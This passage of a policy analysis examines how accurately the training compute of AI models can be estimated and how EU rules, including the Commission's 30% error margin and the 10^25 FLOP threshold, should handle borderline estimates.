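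Two estimates can agree closely and both be wrong if they omit the same compute. Suppose a developer publishes its chip-hours and token count for pre-training but says nothing about a long phase of reinforcement learning. Both methods would leave out that phase, so both estimates could be far too low even if they matched.

The two estimates also share inputs, because MFU is calculated with the architecture-based formula. They will therefore usually be close for a model with a published MFU. If the developer published no MFU, whoever made the hardware-based estimate had to assume one, and the gap partly reflects how accurate that assumption was. The figure of 1.4 could therefore be higher or lower than the typical error. It also comes only from developers that were open about their training, which excludes most of the leading companies.

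Erben and colleagues propose that regulators take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one, and the higher one is about 1.18 times the mean. An annex to the study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would be about 1% lower in this case. Averaging is a reasonable way to settle on one number, but the error could still exceed 18%, because the true value may not lie between the two estimates.

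Erben and colleagues also cite *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. It found that the two methods typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. Sevilla and Heim worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent. The later sample must also include at least one larger gap.

Better records narrow the gap a lot. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The formula leaves out attention, an error that always lowers the estimate. Correcting it also brings the result closer to the hardware-based estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁵, which is 16% above the simple figure but only 8% above the detailed one.

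Reflection's model Beam also had a gap of about 8% once the estimate excluded unproductive time. The evidence is limited to two openly documented models, but it suggests that much of the average gap of 1.4 comes from missing information.

### The effect of utilisation

The missing information is usually utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory, and because some calculations can't start until others have finished. The shortfall depends on the model, the network between the chips and the skill of the engineers, so an outsider can't look it up in a data sheet.

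The compute estimate for the European Commission's Model H, the language model with 370,000 H100-hours, depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At the Commission's assumption of 50%, the estimate is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20%, the bottom of the usual range for language models, it would be 2.6 × 10²³, and at 60% it would be 7.9 × 10²³, three times the estimate at 20%.

Even that range may be too high. If this 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the highest count among the other language models on the Commission's list, the architecture-based formula gives only about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 16%.

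For Model B, an image generator on the same list, the assumed utilisation determines whether the model reaches the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation for the model's 200,000 A100-hours and arrived at about 10²³ FLOP. Any utilisation below about 46% would put Model B under the threshold.

Estimators assume different ranges for hardware utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pre-training by two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a lower range because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

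Compute is even harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. With the 1–10% range, compute estimated from a known number of chip-hours could vary by a factor of ten. This uncertainty mattered little when reinforcement learning was about 1% of total training compute, but developers have since expanded it greatly.

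An unknown number format can add to the uncertainty. MedBERT's developer trained the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week, but didn't report the format or whether the training used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. According to Epoch AI, those omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has the necessary details, because the hardware-based method usually requires assuming a utilisation figure.

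### How errors combine

The hardware-based formula multiplies four inputs, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. Suppose a developer's figures are typically off by 1% for the number of chips, 2% for the running time, 3% for the peak speed and 15% for utilisation. If the errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

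√(1² + 2² + 3² + 15²) = √239 ≈ 15%

The total error is almost the same as the error in utilisation alone. Perfect records of the other three inputs would barely improve the estimate, but halving the utilisation error to 7.5% would cut the total error to about 8%.

If all four figures are too high, nothing cancels, and the errors multiply:

1.01 × 1.02 × 1.03 × 1.15 ≈ 1.22

The estimate is then 22% too high. If all four are too low by the same percentages, it is 20% too low. Errors can easily all push the estimate in the same direction if one person fills in every uncertain input and prefers a low total.

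Errors can also repeat from one model to the next. Suppose someone adds up the compute of ten equally large models, and each estimate is typically off by 30%. The total will typically be off by about 9% if the errors are independent, but by the full 30% if the same wrong assumption about utilisation caused them all.

Denain and Wu allowed for this when they estimated how much MiniMax and Z.ai had spent on final training runs. They ran 50,000 simulations, each applying one randomly drawn utilisation figure and one randomly drawn chip price to every model. Drawing separate values for each model would have made the total look more certain than it was.

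One badly documented model can also account for most of the uncertainty in a total. Denain and Wu estimated that MiniMax spent $5 million to $51 million training its video generator Hailuo 02. Their middle estimate of $18 million was about 40% of the company's total for the year.

### What outsiders can work out

A developer can look up its own parameters, tokens, chip-hours and number formats, and it can measure utilisation. It is mainly uncertain about work done elsewhere and phases it measured poorly, such as reinforcement learning. Outsiders often have none of these figures. Epoch AI notes that some developers say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

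Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they could be. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, so the true value should fall inside the range nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Possible error, up or down | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

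The grade reflects the least certain of three figures: training compute, parameters and dataset size. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a poor grade if its dataset size is unclear. "Confident" also covers figures that developers reported directly, where the real error may be far smaller than a factor of three.

The grades are often too broad to describe a particular model. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, that grade would mean GPT-4 used anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a separate list of 33 models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

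That list shows how little is public about the largest models. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and most of those nine come from published parameters and token counts. It gives no figure for eight of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judges from their performance and their developers' computing resources that they passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they passed it.

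Judgement can shift an estimate in ways that readers can't see from the final number. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model was trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had reportedly used 10²⁵ FLOP according to its developer.

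### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. It takes the median of these results as its estimate.

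To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵. Most of the "true" values in this test are also estimates. The value for Llama, for example, is the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula.

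The method has become less useful as training has changed. Newer models achieve the same scores with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates their training compute. Epoch AI left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute when answering questions, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute.

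### Ranges for the leading models

Even for the best-known models of 2025, the high end of the estimates is usually at least four times the low end. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's list of large models, its analysis of OpenAI's spending and its estimate of the resources used to train Grok 4.

| Model | Evidence | Estimate | Highest figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Comparison with other models | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 |
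| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Developer's remark that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | Reports and satellite images of the data centre, likely training dates | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | 4.6, in chip-hours |
| Grok 3 | Training time, available hardware, company statements | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No range given |
| Grok 4 | Details of Grok 3, assumed increase in scale | 246 million H100-hours | No range given |

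The ranges are of different kinds. Those for GPT-4.5 combine the 10th percentiles of both inputs at the low end and the 90th percentiles at the high end, and both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The uncertainty is much greater for some models that aren't in the table. Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo, a video generator that OpenAI released in late 2024, runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

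Two methods of estimating GPT-4.5's training compute also give different answers. The hardware-based estimate is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the smallest cluster and shortest run in the table, at 20% utilisation in a 16-bit format, and about 8 × 10²⁶ for the largest cluster and longest run at 60%. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently based on benchmark scores. That is near the bottom of the hardware-based range, so either the run was unusually small and inefficient or the benchmarks led to an underestimate.

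The compute and chip-time figures for Grok 4 are consistent only under a fairly optimistic assumption about chip efficiency. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million H100-hours would require the chips to average about 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is near the top of the usual range, and unlikely if reinforcement learning took up much of the time. Training partly in an 8-bit format could explain the high rate.

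There seem to be no comparable public ranges for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none released that year. A 2025 model still held the compute record in mid-2026, but this may reflect limited disclosure more than the size of newer training runs.

Information about whole companies only partly makes up for missing records of individual training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was the only leading laboratory to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, which it gave in terms of electrical power. The company had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. This figure limits how much computing capacity OpenAI could have used for training, but doesn't show how the company divided its chips among training runs, experiments and customers.

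Outsiders can sometimes rank two models by training compute with more confidence than they can estimate the compute of either one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI got better results with less compute by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. If an estimator assumes the wrong utilisation for both models, both figures will be wrong by a similar factor, and their order won't change. The error doesn't cancel in this way when a developer compares its estimate with a legal threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number.

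## How much error should be allowed?

The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues have each proposed a percentage limit for estimates of training compute. The limits apply to different things, so an estimate can meet one and fail another.

| Source | Figure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% of the reported estimate | Gap between the estimate and the true total |
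| Frontier Model Forum | Under 5% of total compute | Combined effect of deliberate simplifications |
| Erben and colleagues | Under 20% of total compute | Combined size of activities a developer needn't track in detail |

Casper and colleagues give no number and leave "tolerable error margins" to regulators or standards bodies.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, a developer may ignore minor operations, such as normalisation or the small networks that choose the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, if leaving them all out changes the compute total by less than 5%. The developer can check this by working out what the ignored operations would have added. The rule doesn't limit errors in uncertain inputs, so an estimate can meet it and still be 40% too high because of a bad guess about utilisation.

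For Llama 3.1 405B, ignoring attention lowers the compute estimate by about 6%, which exceeds the Forum's 5% limit but is well within the Commission's 30%. The Forum's own hardware-based method ignores utilisation, so its estimates can't be accurate to anywhere near 5%.

Erben and colleagues' 20% limit is more about how much compute a developer can leave unitemized than about how accurate its estimate must be. The developer would certify that everything it hasn't reported individually adds up to less than 20% of total compute, and the regulator could still ask for details of any item. They chose 20% by rounding up the typical gap of about 18% that remains after averaging two estimates, reasoning that smaller items can't be distinguished from measurement error. But if a developer omits a full 20%, the true total is 25% above the reported one. To stay within the Commission's margin, the rest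 of the compute could then be at most 4% higher than the developer thinks.

### How the EU margin went from 5% to 30%

The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, presumed that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. It had no 30% margin. The 5% rule resembles the Forum's but omits the word "cumulatively". Read literally, it would have let a developer make ten approximations of 4% each.

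The draft also set no limit on the error in the total, however uncertain a developer's estimates for synthetic data were. It required developers to report the total to two significant figures, and that rounding alone can change a number by nearly 5%.

Much of the response was about whether compute was a suitable measure at all. The software industry association BSA (2025) warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers. The German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe objected in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that token counts are hard to find and that the usual formula can be inaccurate because it is unclear which preparatory steps to include.

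FIZ Karlsruhe wanted two thresholds for general-purpose models if the Commission insisted on using compute. A model below the lower threshold would be exempt, a model above the upper one would be covered, and regulators would weigh other factors for anything in between. A moderate error could then move a model into or out of case-by-case review, but not directly from exempt to covered. This would make more work for regulators, who would have to judge every model between the thresholds.

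Microsoft came closest to asking for a margin. In its paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it pointed out that there is no standard method of measuring training compute, and asked the AI Office to let companies use "robust estimation methods" if they could explain their calculations. It also wanted to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data, because it considered that compute technically infeasible to isolate. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a paper on the AI Act on 23 June 2025, a month after the consultation closed, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

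Casper and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, supported the draft's allowance for reasonable estimates. They were more worried about activities that developers could leave out of the count. Neither they nor Microsoft proposed a percentage for the allowed error.

The 30% margin appeared in the final guidelines of July 2025. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final text with the earlier one, describes the change as a move from allowing approximations to requiring accuracy within a set margin. The European Commission doesn't explain why it chose 30%. It took advice from the expert group that produced Erben and colleagues' study, which recommends "an allowed margin of error" but doesn't give a figure.

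The final rule is more lenient than the draft in some ways and stricter in others. A developer no longer has to keep its simplifications under 5% to be sure they are acceptable. But a developer that buys a lot of synthetic data now has to keep the error in its total within 30%, whereas the draft set no limit.

The Commission can also change the figure without new legislation, and it has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience with enforcement, court rulings or changes in technology make this necessary.

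### What the 30% permits

The European Commission measures the margin against the reported estimate, so an estimate E is acceptable if the true value lies between 0.7E and 1.3E. A developer whose true compute is T may therefore report anything from 0.77T to 1.43T. Two estimates of the same training run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and both be within the margin.

The margin is wide enough that some developers don't need to measure utilisation. If a developer assumes 40%, its estimate is acceptable as long as the true figure was between 28% and 52% and its other inputs are right. That range includes the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. Denain and Wu's main range for reinforcement learning is 5–20%, which is too wide for any single assumption to be safe, so a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning needs to measure utilisation.

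The guidelines don't specify how confident the provider must be that the true value lies within the 30% margin. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%, about a third of estimates will miss by more than the margin. For 95% of estimates to fall within it, the standard deviation can be only about 15%. Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence level to the grades in its database, and the Commission could do the same in one sentence.

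The estimate also only has to be accurate "in the providers' best judgement". A provider therefore meets the test if it honestly and carefully arrives at a figure that is 50% too low. It fails if it believes its figure could easily be 50% off, even if the figure happens to be exact. The test isn't wholly subjective, because providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. If a provider documented an assumption of 20% utilisation but its own logs recorded 45%, it can hardly claim that 20% was its best judgement.

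The margin covers errors in estimating the right quantity, so a provider can't use it to justify leaving out a whole category of compute that the guidelines include. It also doesn't change the threshold in the AI Act, which refers to the compute actually used.

A weakness of the rule is that the margin stays the same throughout a model's life. Before training, 30% is reasonable because the developer has to forecast utilisation and may change its plans. Once training is over, the two methods can agree much more closely. After corrections, they agreed to within about 8% for both Llama and Beam. A regulator could reasonably keep 30% for forecasts and ask for perhaps 10–15% on training that a developer has completed on its own chips.

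### Does averaging two estimates help?

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and would compare their geometric mean with the threshold. When the estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4, the mean is 18% above the lower one and about 15% below the higher one. If the true value lies between the two, the mean is well within the Commission's margin.

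That holds on average, but not for every pair. If the true value lies between the two estimates, the mean is certain to be within 30% of it only when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.69 or less. At a factor of 2, the higher estimate is 41% above the mean. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer hasn't complied, but even with an eightfold gap, the mean could be wrong by a factor of 2.8. A factor of about 1.7 would be a better threshold for requiring an explanation.

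The choice of average matters more as the gap grows. The harmonic mean, which the study's annex recommends instead, is 13% lower than the geometric mean for a threefold gap and 42% lower for a tenfold gap. A rule would have to specify which mean to use.

Averaging two estimates can't remove an error they share. Suppose a developer's two estimates are 2 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric mean of about 2.4 × 10²⁵. If both leave out 10²⁵ FLOP used to generate synthetic data the developer bought, the true total could easily be 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is 42% above the mean.

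Averaging two estimates can also preserve an error that the developer could correct, so looking for the cause of the gap between them can be more useful. The geometric mean of Beam's first two pre-training estimates is 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but removing the unproductive time lowers the hardware-based estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues describe the geometric mean as "more conservative", but also say that it favours neither method. The second description is more accurate, because a conservative rule would use the higher estimate, which in the average case is 18% above the geometric mean. That rule would also be harder to manipulate. A developer that halves either of its two estimates lowers the geometric mean by 29%. Under the conservative rule, lowering only the smaller estimate would change nothing, and halving the result would usually require lowering both.

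### Where the error comes from

The Commission's 30% margin is an "overall" one, so a developer can be very unsure about a small part of the total as long as it knows the large parts well. An error in one component changes the total by that component's share multiplied by its relative error. If bought data account for an estimated 5% of the compute but the true figure could be three times as large, the total could be 10% higher than estimated. The true figure would have to be seven times the estimate to use up the 30% margin.

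A developer can use this to draw up an error budget, as in the following invented example:

| Component | Share of the estimated total | How far off it could be | Most it could add to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 80% | 10% higher | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | Twice as large | 12% |
| Bought synthetic data | 5% | Three times as large | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 3% | 50% higher | 1.5% |
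| **Total** | **100%** | | **31.5%** |

If every component is at its highest value, the true total is 31.5% above the estimate, just outside the margin. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of about 18%, well within the margin. The developer therefore passes if the margin only has to cover a likely range but fails if it has to cover the worst case, and the guidelines don't specify which applies.

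The budget also shows which records are worth improving. Reinforcement learning is the largest source of uncertainty here, although it is less than a sixth the size of pre-training. If better logs showed that reinforcement learning was at most 50% higher than estimated, the worst case would fall from 31.5% to 25.5%. Perfect records of fine-tuning would lower the worst case by only 1.5 percentage points.

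Even a rough estimate of minor activities is better than leaving them out under Erben and colleagues' 20% exemption. If these activities make up a fifth of the total, an estimate of them that is 50% too low makes the total only 10% too low, compared with 20% if they are left out.

### Symmetric and cautious rules

Under the Commission's margin, an estimate can be 30% too high or 30% too low, and providers don't have to report their central estimate. A provider that believes it used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 2 × 10²⁵, because the higher figure is only 25% above the lower. Developers near a threshold therefore have a reason to report the low end of their range.

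A cautious rule would instead require developers to report the high end of their uncertainty range. EU emissions rules do something similar when data are missing. If a developer's estimate is E and the true value could be 30% higher, the developer would report 1.3E. This removes the advantage of choosing a low figure. It also rewards better measurement, because a developer that cuts its uncertainty to 10% can report 1.1E. Under a rule that allows 30% error in either direction, a developer already within that margin gains nothing by being more exact.

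Cautious estimates can bring in developers that are actually below a threshold, and they penalise those whose uncertainty comes from a supplier's secrecy rather than their own poor records. They can also overstate the total if a regulator applies caution to each input separately. In the example above, taking the high end of every component adds 31.5%, while a realistic high end for the total adds about 18%. The regulator should therefore apply caution once, to the total.

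Erben and colleagues use both approaches. They take the geometric mean of the two methods' estimates, but when programs share a chip, they deliberately overestimate by assuming the shortest number format in use. If most of the work was in a 16-bit format, assuming an 8-bit one could nearly double the estimate. They argue that moderate errors matter little because thresholds are set at powers of ten, and give the example of reporting a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 4 × 10²⁵ (a 100% overestimate, which they call 200%). That is true far from a threshold, but a much smaller overestimate would put a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the EU's threshold.

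Taken literally, the Commission's margin would rule out such overestimates, since the true value would be less than 70% of the reported one. There is little reason to forbid them, because a developer that reports too much compute only risks taking on extra duties. Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 H100 chips for 30 days in a 16-bit format, and no other work counts towards the model's total. Even at peak speed, the chips could perform only 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, the true figure would be 2 × 10²⁴, so reporting the peak figure would overstate compute by a factor of 2.5. The peak figure would still prove that the model is below the threshold, and the company would not need to measure utilisation.

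A one-sided margin would limit how far the true value may exceed the reported one, but let developers overestimate as much as they like. Overestimates do harm in statistics on training compute, so the regulator could also ask for a central estimate for that purpose.

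## Can thresholds stay reliable if the figures are estimates?

An estimate with a known limit on its error is enough to classify most models. Under the European Commission's margin, the true figure may lie up to 30% above or below the estimate. For the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives three zones:

- **Below 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**, the model is under the threshold. Even if the true figure is 30% higher than the estimate, it does not exceed 10²⁵.
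- **Above 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP**, the model is over the threshold, even if the true figure is 30% lower.
- **In between** is the borderline range, where the permitted error leaves the answer open.

### How wide is the borderline range?

The top of the range is 1.86 times the bottom. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1.86 in about five months. A developer that releases one flagship model a year and increases its training compute at the same pace therefore has roughly a 40% chance of ever releasing a flagship in the range.

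A smaller permitted error narrows the range considerably:

| Permitted error | Borderline estimates for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ | About 5 months |
| 15% | 8.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.18 × 10²⁵ | About 2.5 months |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.11 × 10²⁵ | About 1.5 months |

The eight models that the European Commission used to set its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP include two borderline cases. Model B, the image generator that would fall below the threshold at a utilisation of 46%, comes to 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. Model C, a language model with 600 million parameters, comes to 1.3 × 10²³. (The list isn't a fair sample, because the Commission chose the threshold to fit models of about this size.)

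Model C's case is easier for its developer to settle than Model B's, because its estimate uses known parameter and token counts. Its real error is therefore probably well below 30%, and the model is probably over the threshold. Model B's estimate depends on a guess about utilisation, which only its developer's records could replace.

### How many models are near the threshold?

The effect of moderate errors depends on how many models lie close to a threshold, which Erben and colleagues don't consider when they argue that such errors matter little because thresholds are set at powers of ten. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, doubling every estimate would push 30% of them above 10²⁵.

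The same principle applies in industrial testing. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, explains that a factory that rarely makes items near a tolerance limit has few chances to make a wrong decision, even with an imperfect instrument.

For AI models, the best available guide is the forecast in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). As of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two had exceeded 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (90% interval of 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

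The median forecasts leave about 84 models between the two thresholds. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models just below 10²⁵ are equally common, about 23 models would fall in the borderline range by the end of 2028. This figure is rough because the forecast is uncertain by a factor of three and smaller models are probably more common than larger ones. It suggests that the permitted error leaves most models' status clear, but that borderline cases are too numerous to treat as exceptions.

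### Will models cluster just below the threshold?

The even spread assumes that developers ignore the threshold when they plan a model. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, suggest that developers might instead train models only up to the threshold to avoid regulation. They warn that these models could be more error-prone and harmful as a result.

This is a prediction, and there seems to be no measured evidence of clustering so far. That absence means little, because public estimates are too imprecise to show clustering. Epoch AI's best grade allows a threefold error, so a group of models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Notifications to the Commission can't show it either, since only providers that expect to cross the threshold have to send them. The Commission could look for clustering by requesting the compute figures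 in the technical documentation of models below the threshold.

Clustering just under 10²⁵ FLOP could happen in two ways, which call for different responses. In the first, a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might stop at 9.5 × 10²⁴, giving up about a fifth of its compute and probably little capability. This is lawful, and the developer's estimate would be honest. A leading developer has less reason to do this, because staying under 10²⁵ would mean training with about a fiftieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

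A developer could instead train the larger model and report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the 30% margin. If it knew the true figure was higher, it would still breach the requirement to use its best judgement, but a regulator would find that hard to show from the reported number alone. The developer gives up less with this kind of clustering because it keeps the larger model, but a well-chosen decision rule can remove most of the reward for it.

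### Which side should bear the uncertainty?

A regulator has to decide how to act on an estimate that could be too high or too low. Measurement scientists have standard rules for such decisions.

The simplest rule is to take the measurement at face value. OIML calls this simple acceptance or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. If a measured value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so users of the rule usually limit the uncertainty as well. In one use of the rule for checking measuring instruments, the uncertainty may be at most a third of the instrument's largest permitted error. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's national accreditation body, explains that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own.

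The Commission's approach is close to simple acceptance, with the 30% margin as a cap on the uncertainty. But a notification may also be due when crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which could include models with estimates below it. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%, a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has about a 23% chance of exceeding the threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether that is likely enough to require notification.

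A regulator that mainly wants to avoid missing models can add what measurement scientists call a guard band. The regulator would then exempt a model only if its estimate were below the threshold by a set amount, commonly twice the standard uncertainty. With a standard uncertainty of 15%, the cut-off is 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of the borderline range. A model estimated at that figure would have about a 2.3% chance of being over the threshold.

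For a developer with that uncertainty, the safety band gives the same result as requiring notification at the cautious end of the 30% margin. The two rules differ for developers with more precise estimates. At an uncertainty of 5%, the safety band shrinks and the cut-off rises to 9.1 × 10²⁴, whereas a flat 30% margin would leave it at 7.7 × 10²⁴.

The band can also protect the party under inspection. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded the 100 km/h limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar shows at least about 107 km/h. Applying the same standard of proof to compute estimates with 15% uncertainty would exempt models estimated at up to 1.86 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

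The table compares the rules using the 84 models from the forecast, again spread evenly. It assumes that developers are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

| Rule | Model is covered if the estimate exceeds | Models wrongly exempt | Models needlessly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value, 15% uncertainty | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2 | About 2 |
| Cautious end or safety band, 15% uncertainty | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost none | About 10 |
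| Safety band, 5% uncertainty | 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost none | 3 or 4 |
| Clear proof, 15% uncertainty | 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 13 | Almost none |

Taking estimates at face value leads to the fewest mistakes overall when the estimates are honest. But if every developer reported the lowest figure that the margin allows, this approach would miss about 10 models. The cautious rule would miss none, because adding 30% to those figures would bring them back to the true ones, and it would no longer cover models needlessly. The case for the cautious rule therefore depends on how much the regulator trusts the estimates. Where a missed model could do serious harm, a rule that works whether or not the estimates are honest is preferable.

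The comparison also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A wrongly exempt model may reach the market without the required risk assessment, while a needlessly covered one wastes its developer's money and time. Lawmakers can reduce both harms by making the duties rise in steps with compute, as in a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI described by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The rule prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and requires investors to report others starting at 10²³. If an investor wrongly places a system just below 10²⁵, the Treasury may still learn of the deal.

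### Correcting a wrong classification

EU law also lets a provider contest the result after the estimate. If its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with actual or forecast test results. This should help borderline models, because the Commission judges them against the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used far less compute than the largest known training runs.

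A provider that takes this route must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The provider can't succeed by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses risks even when they are mitigated.

In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they argue that the threshold needn't be perfect. But the designation may come late, because the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, and by then the model may have been in use for months. The Commission also has to notice the model without a notification from the provider.

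### A rough estimate first, a precise one near the threshold

Precise estimates are expensive, and most developers don't need one to know which side of the threshold they are on. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using a quick hardware-based estimate to narrow down the models under consideration, then deciding whether more precision is warranted. It doesn't set out the steps, but they could work as follows for a model trained on H100 chips in a 16-bit format:

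1. The developer adds up its chip-hours. Below 2.8 million, the run can't have reached 10²⁵ FLOP even at peak speed, so the developer can stop unless it also used a lot of outside compute. Above 14 million, the run is over the threshold at any utilisation above 20%.
2. Between those figures, the developer measures utilisation and makes an ordinary estimate, accurate to within 30%.
3. If the result is in the borderline range, the developer uses both methods, calculates each phase separately and asks suppliers for their figures, aiming for an error of at most 10%.
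4. If the estimate is still between 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer notifies the regulator.

With the same even spread of models, about 60 would need the second step, 23 the third and seven the fourth. The strictest demands would fall on the few developers for whom precision could change the legal result. This largely resolves the conflict between making the rules practical and making them reliable, at least for compute the developer can measure. If most of the uncertainty comes from a supplier's secret model, the third step may not reduce the error to 10%, in which case more models will need the fourth.

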